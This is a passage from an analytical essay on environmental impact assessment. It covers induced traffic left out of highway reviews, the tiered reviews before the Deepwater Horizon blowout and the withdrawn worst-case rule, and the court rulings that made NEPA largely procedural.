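*Environmental Reviews Fail to Accurately Analyze Induced Vehicle Travel from Highway Expansion* (Volker, Lee and Handy, 2021) examined the reviews of five California highway expansions. Two did not mention induced travel, the extra driving that an expansion causes. Only two analyzed it in detail, in replies to comments rather than in the original analysis. Three estimated its size, and all three estimates were lower than the researchers' own, two by a factor of about ten.

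The researchers got their figures from a calculator developed at their university, which multiplies existing traffic by the percentage increase in lane-miles and the elasticity. They compared one forecast with another, so the result does not show how much driving the five roads actually induced. But a tenfold gap is much too large to come from the choice of elasticity, since using 0.7 instead of 1.0 would lower an estimate by only 30 percent.

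The journal article behind this brief, *Induced Vehicle Travel in the Environmental Review Process*, puts much of the blame on the computer models agencies use to forecast traffic. Many of these models do not feed the new travel times back into the steps that determine how often and how far people travel, so they can predict that drivers will switch to the faster road but not that they will take extra trips.

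Better software would not be enough, because officials can choose not to use it. When Danish officials studied adding motorway lanes to a bridge, they had a model that included induced traffic but used one that did not, apparently because they expected the effect to be negligible. A member of the Danish parliament's transport committee told Næss and colleagues that politicians had been keen to count induced traffic on a planned toll link to Germany, because the project's finances depended on it, but were less keen to count it in the environmental assessment. "Obviously there is a large degree of freedom associated with these things," the politician said.

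The dispute continues in the United States. In *Pacific Northwest's Largest Highway Project Ever Is in Deep Denial*, Packer (2024) argues that the draft review of a $7.5 billion plan to replace a bridge and widen Interstate 5 between Washington and Oregon ignores induced demand. AASHTO lists an archived proposal for a study that would have compared forecasts in such reviews with results at 20 finished projects.

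### How the omission makes a road look clean

Næss and colleagues had a consulting firm forecast the effects of Nordhavnsvej, a planned road in a congested part of Copenhagen, with and without induced traffic:

| Forecast | Induced traffic left out | Short-term induced traffic included |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per day on the new road | 21,740 | 22,820 |
| Change in CO₂ emissions in the opening year | −897 tons | +1,525 tons |
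| Value of travel time saved (million kroner) | 4,589 | 2,749 |
| Net benefit (million kroner) | 2,157 | 403 |

If a forecast assumes that the number of trips is fixed, it predicts that the new road will reduce the time drivers spend in traffic jams, so they will burn less fuel. An official who saw only that forecast would conclude that building the road was better for the climate. When the forecast includes induced traffic, the road carries just 5 percent more vehicles, but emissions rise instead of falling.

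The time savings shrink by 40 percent because the road is close to capacity, where each additional car slows many others. Existing car drivers save 834 hours per weekday instead of 1,282, while the new drivers save only 37. Both forecasts come from a model, so neither shows what happened after the road opened. The model also left out long-term changes such as people moving farther out, so it probably understates the difference.

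The effect is much smaller where roads have spare capacity. For a motorway in a less congested area outside Copenhagen, the researchers' forecast included more induced traffic, 10 to 11 percent, but the time savings in the first year fell by only 2.7 percent. They expected the difference to grow as general traffic growth used up the spare capacity.

### How an accurate traffic forecast can hide a wrong one

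Follow-up of new roads in Finland rarely compared forecasts with results, but there is a much larger record of traffic forecasts elsewhere. NCHRP Research Report 934, published by the National Academies in 2020, compared forecast and actual traffic for 1,291 road projects in six American states and four European countries. Traffic was 5.6 percent lower than forecast on average. The typical error, ignoring its direction, was 17 percent, and for 90 percent of the projects, traffic was between 38 percent below the forecast and 37 percent above it.

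The forecasts were accurate enough for many engineering decisions. On about 95 percent of the road segments, a perfect forecast would not have changed the number of lanes needed. Traffic fell short of the forecasts on average because of the recession that began in 2008, and without it traffic would have been about 1 percent above them. Forecasts have also become more accurate over time. However, the projects were not a random sample, and many were routine resurfacing jobs, which should induce little traffic. Where agencies had added capacity, traffic was slightly higher than forecast on average, and the forecast errors were larger.

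These comparisons test forecasts of how much traffic a road will carry, but an impact statement also has to predict how much of that traffic the project will cause. Suppose a highway carries 100,000 vehicles a day, and forecasters expect 120,000 in ten years whether or not the state widens it. The state widens it, and ten years later it carries 120,000, as forecast. But if congestion would have held traffic to 108,000 without the widening, the project added 12,000 vehicles a day, when the forecasters had predicted it would add none.

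Nicolaisen and Næss (2013), in *The (in)accuracy of travel demand forecasts in the case of no-build*, could check this kind of no-build forecast for 35 Danish and British projects because construction had not finished by the forecast year. Traffic on the existing roads was on average 7 percent lower than predicted, with a plausible range for that average of about 3 to 11 percent.

The researchers suspected that forecasters had assumed a fixed rate of growth and ignored that drivers tend to avoid congested roads, but they could not test this explanation. The sample may also exaggerate the error, because officials are more likely to postpone a road when traffic grows slowly.

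A 7 percent error in a traffic forecast can matter a great deal on a busy road. In the researchers' example, a lane can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour. Traffic of 1,900 an hour cuts speeds by 21 percent, and 1,995 an hour, just 5 percent more, cuts them by 43 percent. A forecast that is slightly too high for the existing road can therefore greatly exaggerate the congestion expected if nothing is built. Small errors can also add up. If a widened road carries 5 percent more traffic than forecast and the old road would have carried 7 percent less, the assessors have missed an effect equal to 12 percent of the forecast traffic.

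According to *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits* (Goodwin, 2026), a report for the British transport department, England's national road operator, National Highways, overlooked this problem from about 2002 to 2024. Its reviewers looked for induced traffic by comparing counts on new roads with the original forecasts, which had assumed more national traffic growth than occurred. If forecasters expected 20 percent growth, but national growth added only 10 percent and the new road another 10, the count would match the forecast and the reviewers would see no induced traffic. They reported no sign of it at most projects.

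When new roads carried more traffic than forecast in the early 1990s, the department blamed national growth forecasts for being too low. The later reviewers did not correct for national forecasts that were too high. Critics who compared improved roads with similar unimproved ones found substantial induced traffic. National Highways adopted this comparison method in principle in 2024, and the first results appeared in February 2026. The new method is better, but reviewers who don't also count vehicles on nearby roads can mistake drivers who changed routes for new traffic. Goodwin recommends recalculating the earlier results.

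### California's change of test

For years, reviews under California's environmental assessment law judged a project's effect on transportation mainly by traffic delay, so a wider highway looked like an environmental improvement. A 2013 state law, SB 743, led regulators to replace delay with vehicle miles traveled (VMT), so extra driving now counts as harm. The state's guidelines gave road agencies some choice of measure for highway expansions. Streetsblog California's *Caltrans Plans to Measure and Account for New Vehicle Miles Its Transportation* (2019) reported that Caltrans, the state highway agency, had decided to use VMT. Caltrans's rules took effect in 2020.

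The new test has changed some predictions. In 2021 a congressman who supported widening Interstate 80 between Davis and Sacramento said that it would reduce greenhouse gas emissions (Lee, *The Policy and Politics of Highway Expansions*, 2023). The later environmental review predicted a "significant and unavoidable" increase in driving but omitted additional truck traffic, which Caltrans said the law did not require it to measure (Streetsblog USA, *Environmental Groups File Suit Against I-80 Highway Expansion*, 2024).

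The test has had less effect on what the state builds. Caltrans went ahead with widening Interstate 80 although it planned to offset only about half of the extra driving. Environmental groups sued. The judge expected the widening to induce traffic and bring no lasting relief from congestion, but let the approval stand (Streetsblog California's *Judge Blasts, Approves I-80 Causeway Widening Between Davis and Sacramento* (2025)).

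Agencies in Los Angeles approved five freeway expansions in 2019 and early 2020, just before the new rules applied, according to Streetsblog LA's *Metro to Mitigate Increased Driving on Future Freeway Expansion Projects* (2023). One approval in the region in 2019 was a finding of no significant impact for widening Interstate 405.

Some projects have stalled. The California Transportation Commission declined to approve a highway expansion in December 2023 (Curry, 2023, *Highway Expansion Project Not Approved by California Transportation Commission*). Caltrans paused the widening of Interstate 710 in Los Angeles in 2021, but Lee attributes this to air pollution rules and the number of people who would lose their homes. Lee interviewed about 50 people and concluded that local institutions have most of the influence over highway projects and care more about nearby congestion than about statewide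 emissions.

It is too early to say whether the new forecasts are accurate. Lee, Volker and Handy (2026), in *Mitigating VMT from Highway Expansion Projects*, found only six highway expansions that had begun environmental review since Caltrans adopted its 2020 guidance. There is no earlier count to show whether agencies are now proposing fewer. Caltrans (2025) reported that projects take an average of nine years from planning to completion, and that many recently finished ones predate the new policy. At that pace, a highway whose planning began in 2020 would open in 2029, and its full effect on driving would appear between 2032 and 2039.

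### The road agencies' case

Road agencies reasonably argue that a road can be worth building even if it increases driving. People make the extra trips because they value them, and the road may carry more people and goods even if it is as congested as before. The Interstate 80 review acknowledged the increase in driving but concluded that "the proposed project benefits outweigh" it. A forecast can't settle that value judgment, but the judgment depends on the benefits being real. If most of them are time savings, the agency has to include the induced traffic when it calculates those savings.

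Their technical objection is that the calculator treats very different places alike. It uses an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways, while Caltrans (2026) says the effect varies by location and is studying how much. Research is especially limited outside cities, and *Investigating the Ability to Assess VMT Impacts of Rural Capacity-Enhancing Projects* notes that this makes it hard to apply the urban methods to rural highways.

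Agencies have also argued that auxiliary lanes, which typically run between one ramp and the next, do not add capacity and so need no estimate. That may be true of a short lane that only helps drivers merge. But the Interstate 405 widening was approved under an exemption for auxiliary lanes even though it also included a general-purpose lane.

Uncertainty about the elasticity is a good reason to give a range, but it does not justify a forecast of no extra driving. In the county with 1,000 lane-miles of freeway, even an elasticity of 0.5 would add 250 million miles of driving a year.

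## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill

A catastrophic oil spill may not happen for decades, so a forecast that leaves out the largest danger can look accurate for years. Forecasters of road traffic have many chances to notice their errors, because traffic builds up on one widened road after another.

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, about 48 miles off Louisiana. Its crew was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo for the oil company BP when oil and gas surged uncontrollably up the well, an event called a blowout. Eleven workers died and the rig sank. More than four million barrels of oil escaped in the largest spill in US history, according to the 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed to investigate.

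The Minerals Management Service was the federal agency that leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated their drilling. It had reviewed the environmental effects at four stages but never assessed a blowout at this well.

### Four reviews, each relying on earlier ones

NEPA practice lets an agency study a broad program first and refer back to that study in later, narrower documents, which practitioners call tiering. It is lawful, and it saves the agency from describing the Gulf afresh for each of thousands of wells. But it works only if somebody adds the details of each project once they are known. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) sets out the chain for Macondo:

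| Review | Date | What it covered | Analysis of oil spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full impact statement | April 2007 | The national leasing program for 2007–2012, with 21 lease sales | A general description of their effects |
| Full impact statement | April 2007 | 11 lease sales in the western and central Gulf | The chance, size and effects of spills above 1,000 and 10,000 barrels |
| Environmental assessment | October 2007 | Lease Sale 206, which included the Macondo site | Nothing new; it referred back to the second statement |
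| Categorical exclusion | March and April 2009 | BP's exploration plan | None; reviewers relied on the earlier documents |

At the third stage, the agency asked only whether anything important had changed since the April statement. It decided that nothing had and issued a "Finding of No New Significant Impact". At the fourth stage, reviewers checked whether BP's plan threatened fixed features such as shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries. They did not analyze blowouts, because the agency had already analyzed them for the lease sales. The agency then approved BP's drilling permits under another exclusion, which applied because an approved plan already described the well.

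The sale covered 29.8 million acres of seabed, according to a memorandum by congressional staff, the Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010). Nobody knew then which company would drill at the Macondo site or how much oil a blowout there might release. The agency received those details with BP's exploration plan, but it did no further analysis of spills at that stage.

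The exclusions dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. The exclusion for exploration plans did not apply to "relatively untested deepwater" or to new or unusual technology. Macondo lay under almost 5,000 feet of water. By 2010 companies had drilled more than 3,700 wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet, so the agency had some reason to stop calling deep water untested. But experience at 1,000 feet is weak evidence about how to stop a blowout at 5,000 feet. The law also gave the agency only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*, the same project would probably have received a closer review in the eastern Gulf.

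### What the agency predicted and what it had in its files

In the lease sale statement, the agency predicted that a large spill (more than 1,000 barrels) would most likely be about 4,600 barrels. It expected six of the lease sales, including the one with the Macondo site, to spill no more than 26,500 barrels offshore over 40 years. Macondo alone released about 150 times that amount. The agency had also predicted that an underwater blowout would have a "negligible effect" on fish and commercial fishing.

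The agency expected some large spills. It called them "low-probability events" in one part of the statement, but elsewhere it estimated a 69 to 86 percent chance of at least one over 40 years. It left out the possibility of a spill hundreds of times larger than the likely one.

One reason was that the agency used only spill records from US waters since 1964. In 1979 a Mexican well in the Gulf, Ixtoc I, blew out and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months, or roughly 3 to 8 million barrels in total. The agency mentioned Ixtoc when it described how oil harms turtles and birds, but left the spill out of its probability estimates because it happened outside US waters. Differences in equipment or regulation might have justified giving Ixtoc less weight, but not ignoring it entirely.

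The agency's own staff had also examined deepwater blowouts in May 2000. They wrote that stopping one could take 60 to 120 days, including 30 to 90 days to drill a relief well, and they called for more research. The agency decided that none of the proposed studies was a "critical information need" that should hold up drilling. Legal Planet's *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling* (2010) points out that this discussion did not inform the later impact statements. There, the agency cited a Norwegian experiment in which oil released 844 meters down, about half the depth at Macondo, rose to the surface near the source. The agency concluded that ordinary cleanup methods would work. The experiment did not show how long a damaged well would keep flowing or how much of the oil crews could collect.

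BP also estimated that a worst-case blowout at its site would release 162,000 barrels a day. A different office in the agency compared this figure with BP's cleanup plan while the environmental reviewers were applying the exclusion, but the figure never reached the environmental documents. Multiplying it by the 120 days from the 2000 study gives 19 million barrels. That is too high for a realistic forecast, since a well's flow usually weakens and a crew may stop it sooner. But even 25 days at BP's rate would have released about as much oil as Macondo did.

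### How one rare spill can outweigh the likely ones

A forecast of the most likely spill can be accurate and still mislead officials about the total risk. Forecasters can compare common and rare events by their expected loss, which is the size of each loss multiplied by its probability or by the average number of times it will happen.

If large spills occur independently, the agency's 69 to 86 percent chance of at least one corresponds to an average of about 1.2 to 2 spills. The example below uses two, and adds an invented 1 percent chance of a catastrophic blowout:

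| Event over 40 years | Average number | Barrels per event | Expected loss in barrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large spill of the likely size | 2 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| Catastrophic blowout | 0.01 | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |

The blowout accounts for 81 percent of the expected loss, although it will probably never happen. Even if its chance were 1 in 400, it would add more to the expected loss than the ordinary spills. Yet in 99 out of 100 such periods there would be no blowout, and an auditor would find a forecast of 9,200 barrels about right.

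A clean safety record can't easily rule out a risk of this kind. Between 1971 and 1995, companies began drilling 901 wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet, and the agency reported in 2000 that no major blowout had occurred in the Gulf's deep water. If the true risk had been 1 in 300 per well, the chance of no major blowout in 901 wells would still have been about 5 percent. At that risk, with four million barrels spilled per blowout, the expected loss from each new well would be about 13,000 barrels.

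Expected loss is only a rough guide to harm. By that measure, one spill of four million barrels is equal to about 870 spills of 4,600 barrels, even though a fishing community might survive many small spills but not one huge one.

### The rule that required a worst case

For several years, federal rules had required agencies to write about disasters of this kind. A 1978 Council on Environmental Quality regulation covered cases where an agency lacked important information about a serious harm. The agency had to get the information if the cost was reasonable. Otherwise, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it still wanted to go ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" in its impact statement and indicate how probable the worst case was.

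Nicholas Yost, the lawyer who had led the drafting of the regulations, defended the requirement when the council considered limiting it to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, Yost (1983) argued that this limit would exclude the cases the rule was meant to cover. His example was a nuclear plant with a 60 percent chance of melting down within ten years, which nobody would build and officials could reject without special analysis. They need the analysis when a disaster is unlikely but possible, the kind of risk that keeps them from putting nuclear plants in the middle of cities.

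Yost's main example was a proposed deepwater port at Galveston, Texas. The government argued that it did not have to study the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in the bay because this was so unlikely. In 1983, a federal appeals court ruled that agencies had to analyze such an accident even if it was unlikely, and report the low likelihood alongside the analysis. Yost added that the rule imposed little burden, since courts had published fewer than five decisions on it in four years. That count leaves out any work agencies did to avoid being sued, so it probably understates the burden.

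The council set out the opposing case in a notice in the Federal Register (1985). It argued that a worst case has no limit, because a writer can always add another misfortune. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, told the council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The council's main example was a court order that told the Bureau of Land Management to assume that weedkillers in federal forests caused cancer, although the bureau maintained that no credible data showed they could do so at any dose. The council thought such exercises took up time and gave officials no useful information.

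The council withdrew the requirement in 1986. The replacement, published in the Federal Register (1986), required agencies to disclose what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the likely effects. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only if credible evidence supported the analysis and it was not "pure conjecture". They no longer had to indicate the probability of those catastrophes. When critics suggested that some agencies did not want to admit the harm their projects could do, the council replied that the new rule "will not offer them an escape route".

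According to O'Meara's *Worst Case Analysis* (1989), some courts kept requiring worst-case analyses until the Supreme Court ended the practice that year in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*.

The Gulf reviews suggest that the critics were right to worry. In 2010 the council found that the Minerals Management Service had not considered a catastrophic spill reasonably foreseeable, because none had occurred in US waters. But Ixtoc had already happened, and BP had estimated the flow from its own well, so forecasting a huge spill would not have been conjecture. The same analysis could have met both the council's demand for credible evidence and Yost's demand for attention to rare disasters. The main problem was who applied the 1986 rule, not its wording. The rule let the agency proposing to approve the drilling decide which disasters were foreseeable.

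### Forecasts of accidents at four energy projects

Hunsaker and Lee's follow-up of four American energy projects, published alongside Culhane's audit, gives some evidence about how well assessors choose which accidents to study. The projects were the oil storage site at West Hackberry, Three Mile Island, the Trans-Alaska pipeline and an experimental well in Louisiana that produced gas and salty water from deep underground.

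The assessors' worst case for that well was a blowout at twice the planned flow, which never happened. Instead, the liners of two storage pits failed. One pit held drilling mud, and its liner had been torn for about a year before anyone discovered it. The assessors had warned that a leak of drilling mud could leave the soil unable to support plants, but this one did so little damage that workers later used the mud to improve the soil. The other leak raised the salt level in nearby groundwater, but the level returned to normal within about three months.

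Across the four projects, assessors often listed the kind of accident that later happened but spent most of their effort on another kind. At West Hackberry they concentrated on spills during transport, but the disaster was a fire at a storage well. In Alaska they gave more attention to tankers in port than to leaks along the pipeline, which were the accidents Hunsaker and Lee could observe. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground after loading oil at the pipeline's terminal, and the assessors' concern about tankers no longer looked misplaced. As with the stray bullets at Newington Forest, the auditors' judgment depended on the date of the audit.

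Hunsaker and Lee supported the council's plan to drop worst-case analysis. They wanted assessors to use risk assessment, which estimates the chance of different accidents, to decide which ones to study. This would answer the objection that a worst case has no limit, but it requires estimates of very small probabilities, which are often the least reliable numbers available for new technologies. They also proposed that operators use the accident analysis to plan monitoring and emergency response, which would be valuable even if nobody could say how likely an accident was.

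### What a better assessment could have changed

An impact statement that described the Macondo blowout might not have prevented it. The National Commission concluded that the blowout was preventable and traced its immediate causes to mistakes by BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the contractor Halliburton. On April 15, five days before the explosion, the agency approved a change to the well's design that left fewer barriers to rising gas. No one writing a lease sale statement in 2007 could have foreseen that decision.

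A better forecast could have helped more with the response. The commission found that neither industry nor government was ready for a spill of this size, and that crews still relied on floating barriers, skimmers and chemical dispersants, the methods used in the Exxon Valdez cleanup 21 years earlier. If officials had read a forecast of a spill of several million barrels, they might have insisted on equipment for sealing a well at that depth before they allowed drilling, though NEPA would not have required them to.

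The government changed its procedures quickly after the spill. Since 2003 it had exempted most Gulf operators from describing a possible blowout in their exploration plans, and BP's plan did not include one. In June 2010 it ended the exemption and required every operator to submit a blowout scenario and a worst-case estimate of the oil released. It also suspended the exclusion it had used for BP's plan, and said it would write at least an environmental assessment for each deepwater exploration plan for the foreseeable future. The Minerals Management Service had both promoted and policed drilling. The government replaced it with three separate agencies, as the Department of the Interior's *FY 2012 Budget BOEM* (2011) explains.

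The legal basis for studying unlikely disasters has since weakened. The Council on Environmental Quality removed the 1986 rule, along with other regulations, in 2025 and 2026, so offshore reviews now depend on NEPA itself and on the Interior Department's own procedures, which the department must rewrite by June 2027. NEPA still covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, the same phrase under which the Minerals Management Service left out a catastrophic blowout. The 2026 permitting bill, as Waters described it, directed agencies to leave out effects they consider speculative. After Macondo, an agency would find it much harder to defend calling a deepwater blowout speculative, but this does not apply to kinds of disaster that have not yet happened.

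## How American impact assessment became a procedure

The Minerals Management Service finished its environmental reviews before BP drilled the Macondo well, and none of them examined a blowout there. Congress passed NEPA to improve federal decisions, but courts have come to judge compliance mainly by reading the documents. An agency can lose a lawsuit for leaving an effect out of an impact statement, but not because a prediction turns out to be wrong years after the project is finished.

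### Four court rulings

In 1971 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, interpreted NEPA for the first time. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, had always maintained that it had no authority to consider environmental harm. The commission took 11 months after NEPA came into force to adopt full rules. Under those rules, its staff would write an impact statement for each plant, but the board that held the licensing hearing would ignore environmental issues unless somebody raised them. At hearings announced before March 4, 1971, nobody could raise any environmental issue except radiation.

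NEPA requires an environmental impact statement to "accompany" a proposal through an agency's review. The Atomic Energy Commission thought it could comply by sending the statement along with the application. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit said this made "a mockery of the Act", because the board reviewing the application could leave the statement unread. The court treated NEPA's goals as flexible, and said judges could probably overturn a decision for neglecting them only if the agency had acted arbitrarily or clearly given the environment too little weight. But it held agencies strictly to NEPA's procedures, and did not accept cost or delay as an excuse. Agencies now had to weigh environmental effects at every important stage of a decision, and their opponents could sue if they did not.

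In 1980 the Supreme Court made it much harder to use NEPA to challenge an agency's decision itself. New York City wanted to put 160 low-income apartments on a Manhattan site it had earlier reserved for middle-income housing. A report by HUD, the federal housing department, found that another site would be better for the social environment, partly because the city's plan would concentrate public housing in one area. HUD kept the original site because moving the project would delay it by two years. An appeals court objected that HUD should have given environmental factors "determinative weight".

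In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council, Inc. v. Karlen* (1980), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without a full hearing. It held that HUD had considered the environmental consequences and that "NEPA requires no more." Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because he thought the ruling left judges with the "essentially mindless task" of checking whether an agency had considered the environment, even if the agency had then decided to ignore it. Agencies no longer had to fear that a court would use NEPA to make them put the environment first.

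The third case concerned a ski resort that the Forest Service wanted to allow at Sandy Butte in Washington State. The state's largest migratory deer herd spent the winter in the valley below. The Forest Service predicted that the herd might shrink by 15 percent, mainly because of new building on private land. The state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50 percent. The department put the number of deer in the area at more than 30,000, so the forecasts differed by over 10,000 deer. The Forest Service printed both forecasts and listed steps that might protect the deer, though most of those steps depended on the county and the state.

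The appeals court would not accept a forecast that relied on measures nobody had yet developed or tested. It required a detailed mitigation plan and, if the effect on the deer remained uncertain, a worst-case analysis like those federal rules had once required. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989; text on FindLaw). It held that an agency had to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail but did not have to adopt a plan, partly because the Forest Service could not make the county rezone its land.

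The justices added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd. NEPA, they wrote, "merely prohibits uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action." The statement met the law's requirements by disclosing both deer forecasts, so the justices did not have to decide which was better. The resort was never built, so we can't know which forecast was more accurate.

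The most recent of the four rulings was about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved it in 2021 after a review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit canceled the approval, mainly because the board had not said enough about extra drilling in Utah and extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the approval in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). It ruled that the board had to address only the effects of the railway, not those of separate projects, and that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on what an impact statement covers.

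All eight justices who took part agreed on the result. Three preferred a narrower reason, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025). They thought the board could leave out the oil industry's harms because it had no legal power to reject the railway over them.

Lazarus points out in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* that the board had in fact estimated how many new wells the railway would bring and some of the emissions from refining. After this ruling, another agency could probably omit such estimates. A highway agency might leave out the suburban growth that a wider road encourages, although it would have more trouble calling the extra traffic on that road a separate project. Most prediction audits would miss such an omission.

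### Why the statements grew

Judges have good reason not to test an impact statement's accuracy, since they usually read it before the project exists, when nobody knows whether its predictions will come true. They can see whether the agency discussed an effect, explained its reasoning and answered its critics. An agency that wants to survive a lawsuit will therefore spend its money on those things.

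Suppose losing a lawsuit would cost an agency and a developer $20 million in delay. Another 50 pages of analysis would cost $100,000 and reduce the chance of losing by one percentage point. The pages would save an expected $200,000, so they are worth writing even if no official reads them. If the agency instead spent the $100,000 on checking the predictions in an old impact statement, its chance of winning the next lawsuit would barely change.

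The Supreme Court described this incentive in Seven County. In a passage quoted by Mondaq, the majority blamed intrusive rulings for leading "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and write longer statements. The threat of such rulings came from the lower courts. Lazarus notes that the Supreme Court itself has ruled against the environmental side in all 18 NEPA cases it has decided.

In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality published figures on the length of final statements from 2013 to 2018 and the duration of reviews from 2010 to 2018:

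| | Average | Median | Limit since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 661 pages | 447 pages | 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinary complexity |
| Time from the first notice to the decision | 4.5 years | 3.5 years | 2 years for the statement |

The averages are well above the medians because a few reviews were extremely long. On average, final statements were 86 pages longer than drafts, probably in part because agencies add material to answer comments. The statement for the Sandy Butte resort had almost 150 pages of text and 12 appendices. The statement for the Utah railway had more than 600 pages of text and almost 3,000 pages of appendices and replies to comments.

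Most federal actions never get a full statement. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported the council's estimate that about 95 percent of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions, less than 5 percent were environmental assessments, and less than 1 percent were full statements. These shares are rough because most agencies did not routinely count their shorter reviews. If they are about right, complaints about 600-page documents apply to fewer than one review in a hundred, though those reviews cover many of the largest projects.

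Agencies often pay consultants to write the full statements. The same report found that the Energy Department's contractors charged a median of $1.4 million per statement between 2003 and 2012, and an average of $6.6 million. Developers have also been involved from the beginning. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's 1970 rules, a company that wanted to build a nuclear plant wrote its own environmental report, which the staff used to prepare the official statement. Since 2023, developers have been able to write the official document themselves. A consultant whose statement withstands a lawsuit has done what the client needed, even if the project later kills fish.

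Supporters of the Seven County ruling think the courts had turned a reporting duty into a way to block projects. According to the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, lower courts were "hyper-enforcing" NEPA's procedures to the point that the law was often fatal to federal projects. Delay can also harm the environment. An Environmental Law Institute article argues that complying with NEPA under the threat of lawsuits is the main obstacle to building clean energy.

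The delay NEPA causes is harder to measure. A project can also wait for money, a new design or a state permit while its review is under way, so the average of 4.5 years does not measure time lost to paperwork. Lazarus observes that the Supreme Court cited no evidence when it wrote that NEPA had led to fewer railroads, wind turbines and jobs.

### Doubts about paperwork

Joseph Sax, a leading environmental lawyer, was already skeptical in 1973 that agencies make better decisions when they have to explain them. He knew of no solid evidence for it, and called the faith in procedural reform "nine parts myth and one part coconut oil". He thought that agencies required to write a new document would still follow their budgets, their missions and their traditional allies, and that experts on their payroll would still be unlikely to undermine them.

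The water forecasts at American mines were almost uniformly favorable, which fits Sax's warning about experts. But Sax leaves out how outsiders can use an assessment document. In Idaho, comments on a watershed project led a second agency to protect a trout stream.

Karkkainen's main criticism, published in 2002, is that NEPA makes an agency predict everything at once, before the project starts, and then lets it stop studying the effects. Because a full statement is expensive, agencies also try to avoid writing one. They commonly do this by promising enough mitigation to bring the predicted harm below the level that counts as significant, then issuing a finding of no significant impact.

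This may be one of NEPA's most useful effects, since it can make a project less harmful without a long report. But the finding is only as reliable as the promised mitigation, and NEPA does not require anyone to check later that the mitigation worked. The agencies at the Golden Sunlight mine made a finding of this kind in 1990. Karkkainen wanted agencies to monitor the results and correct their mistakes.

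### Science, reform inside agencies and outside scrutiny

Caldwell, who had advised the Senate committee that drafted NEPA, conceded in *Is NEPA Inherently Self-Defeating?* (1979) that some criticisms of the law were well founded. NEPA's defenders have offered three accounts of how it improves decisions, and how much accurate predictions matter depends on which account is right.

Many of the scientists and engineers who write assessments regard them as applied science, in which planners set objectives, design several alternatives, predict the effects of each and choose the best. If NEPA works this way, a bad forecast leads directly to a bad decision. Ortolano and Shepherd call this view "technocratic" and consider it unrealistic, because agency rivalries, corporate power and interest groups often matter more than the studies.

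Friesema and Culhane also thought that critics were holding NEPA to a standard that no bureaucracy meets. They had read several hundred impact statements and found the social science especially poor. A typical statement asserted that the project would create jobs or raise incomes. If it mentioned any other social effect, it often didn't indicate whether to expect an increase or a decrease. In a draft for a New Mexico ski area, the Forest Service discussed the effects on sacred Indian land under the heading "wilderness". They knew of no statement that proposed a way to mitigate a social harm, and only one that hinted at it. This record would be discouraging if NEPA depended on good science.

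In the second account, NEPA reformed agencies from the inside. Before the law, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission could say that protecting fish was someone else's job. NEPA made every agency responsible for the environment and required agencies to draw on several disciplines. An agency that has to write about effects on fish needs a biologist, who may object to a plan long before the public sees it. Such objections can change the plan even when the published forecast is vague.

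Reform of this kind depends on who has power. Ortolano and Shepherd report that under President Marcos, economic ministries in the Philippines obstructed the assessment program when the environmental agency tried to influence projects. In Kenya, similar ministries limited the environmental unit to private industrial projects unconnected to those ministries.

Outsiders may matter more than anyone inside the agency. NEPA requires an agency to publish its plan while there is still time to challenge it, and gives opponents grounds to sue if it does not. The Forest Service's draft for Sandy Butte led the state's game department to put a much higher estimate of the deer loss on the public record. The department also calculated that hunters had brought the state more than $6 million in 1981, and that businesses could lose over half of that if the herd shrank as much as it feared. The draft could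 prompt this response whether or not its forecast was right, because it was public.

American conditions favor this kind of scrutiny because citizens can get government documents fairly easily and private groups often sue. Ortolano and Shepherd report that French law also required officials to consider the environment, but specialists and civil servants dominated the process and the public had little influence. They add that private groups in France were using appeals more by the early 1990s.

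Lazarus combines the second and third accounts in a reply to the Supreme Court, which had called NEPA "purely procedural". Officials may not want to look for harm, but once a review has made them find it, they regularly choose a less damaging alternative or add mitigation. Other federal agencies with more expertise sometimes reveal a problem serious enough to stop a project. If an agency's own review records a serious harm and the agency disregards it, a court can also strike down the decision as arbitrary under a different law, the Administrative Procedure Act. The Strycker's Bay ruling therefore gives agencies less freedom than it seems to.

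### Projects that change before anyone applies

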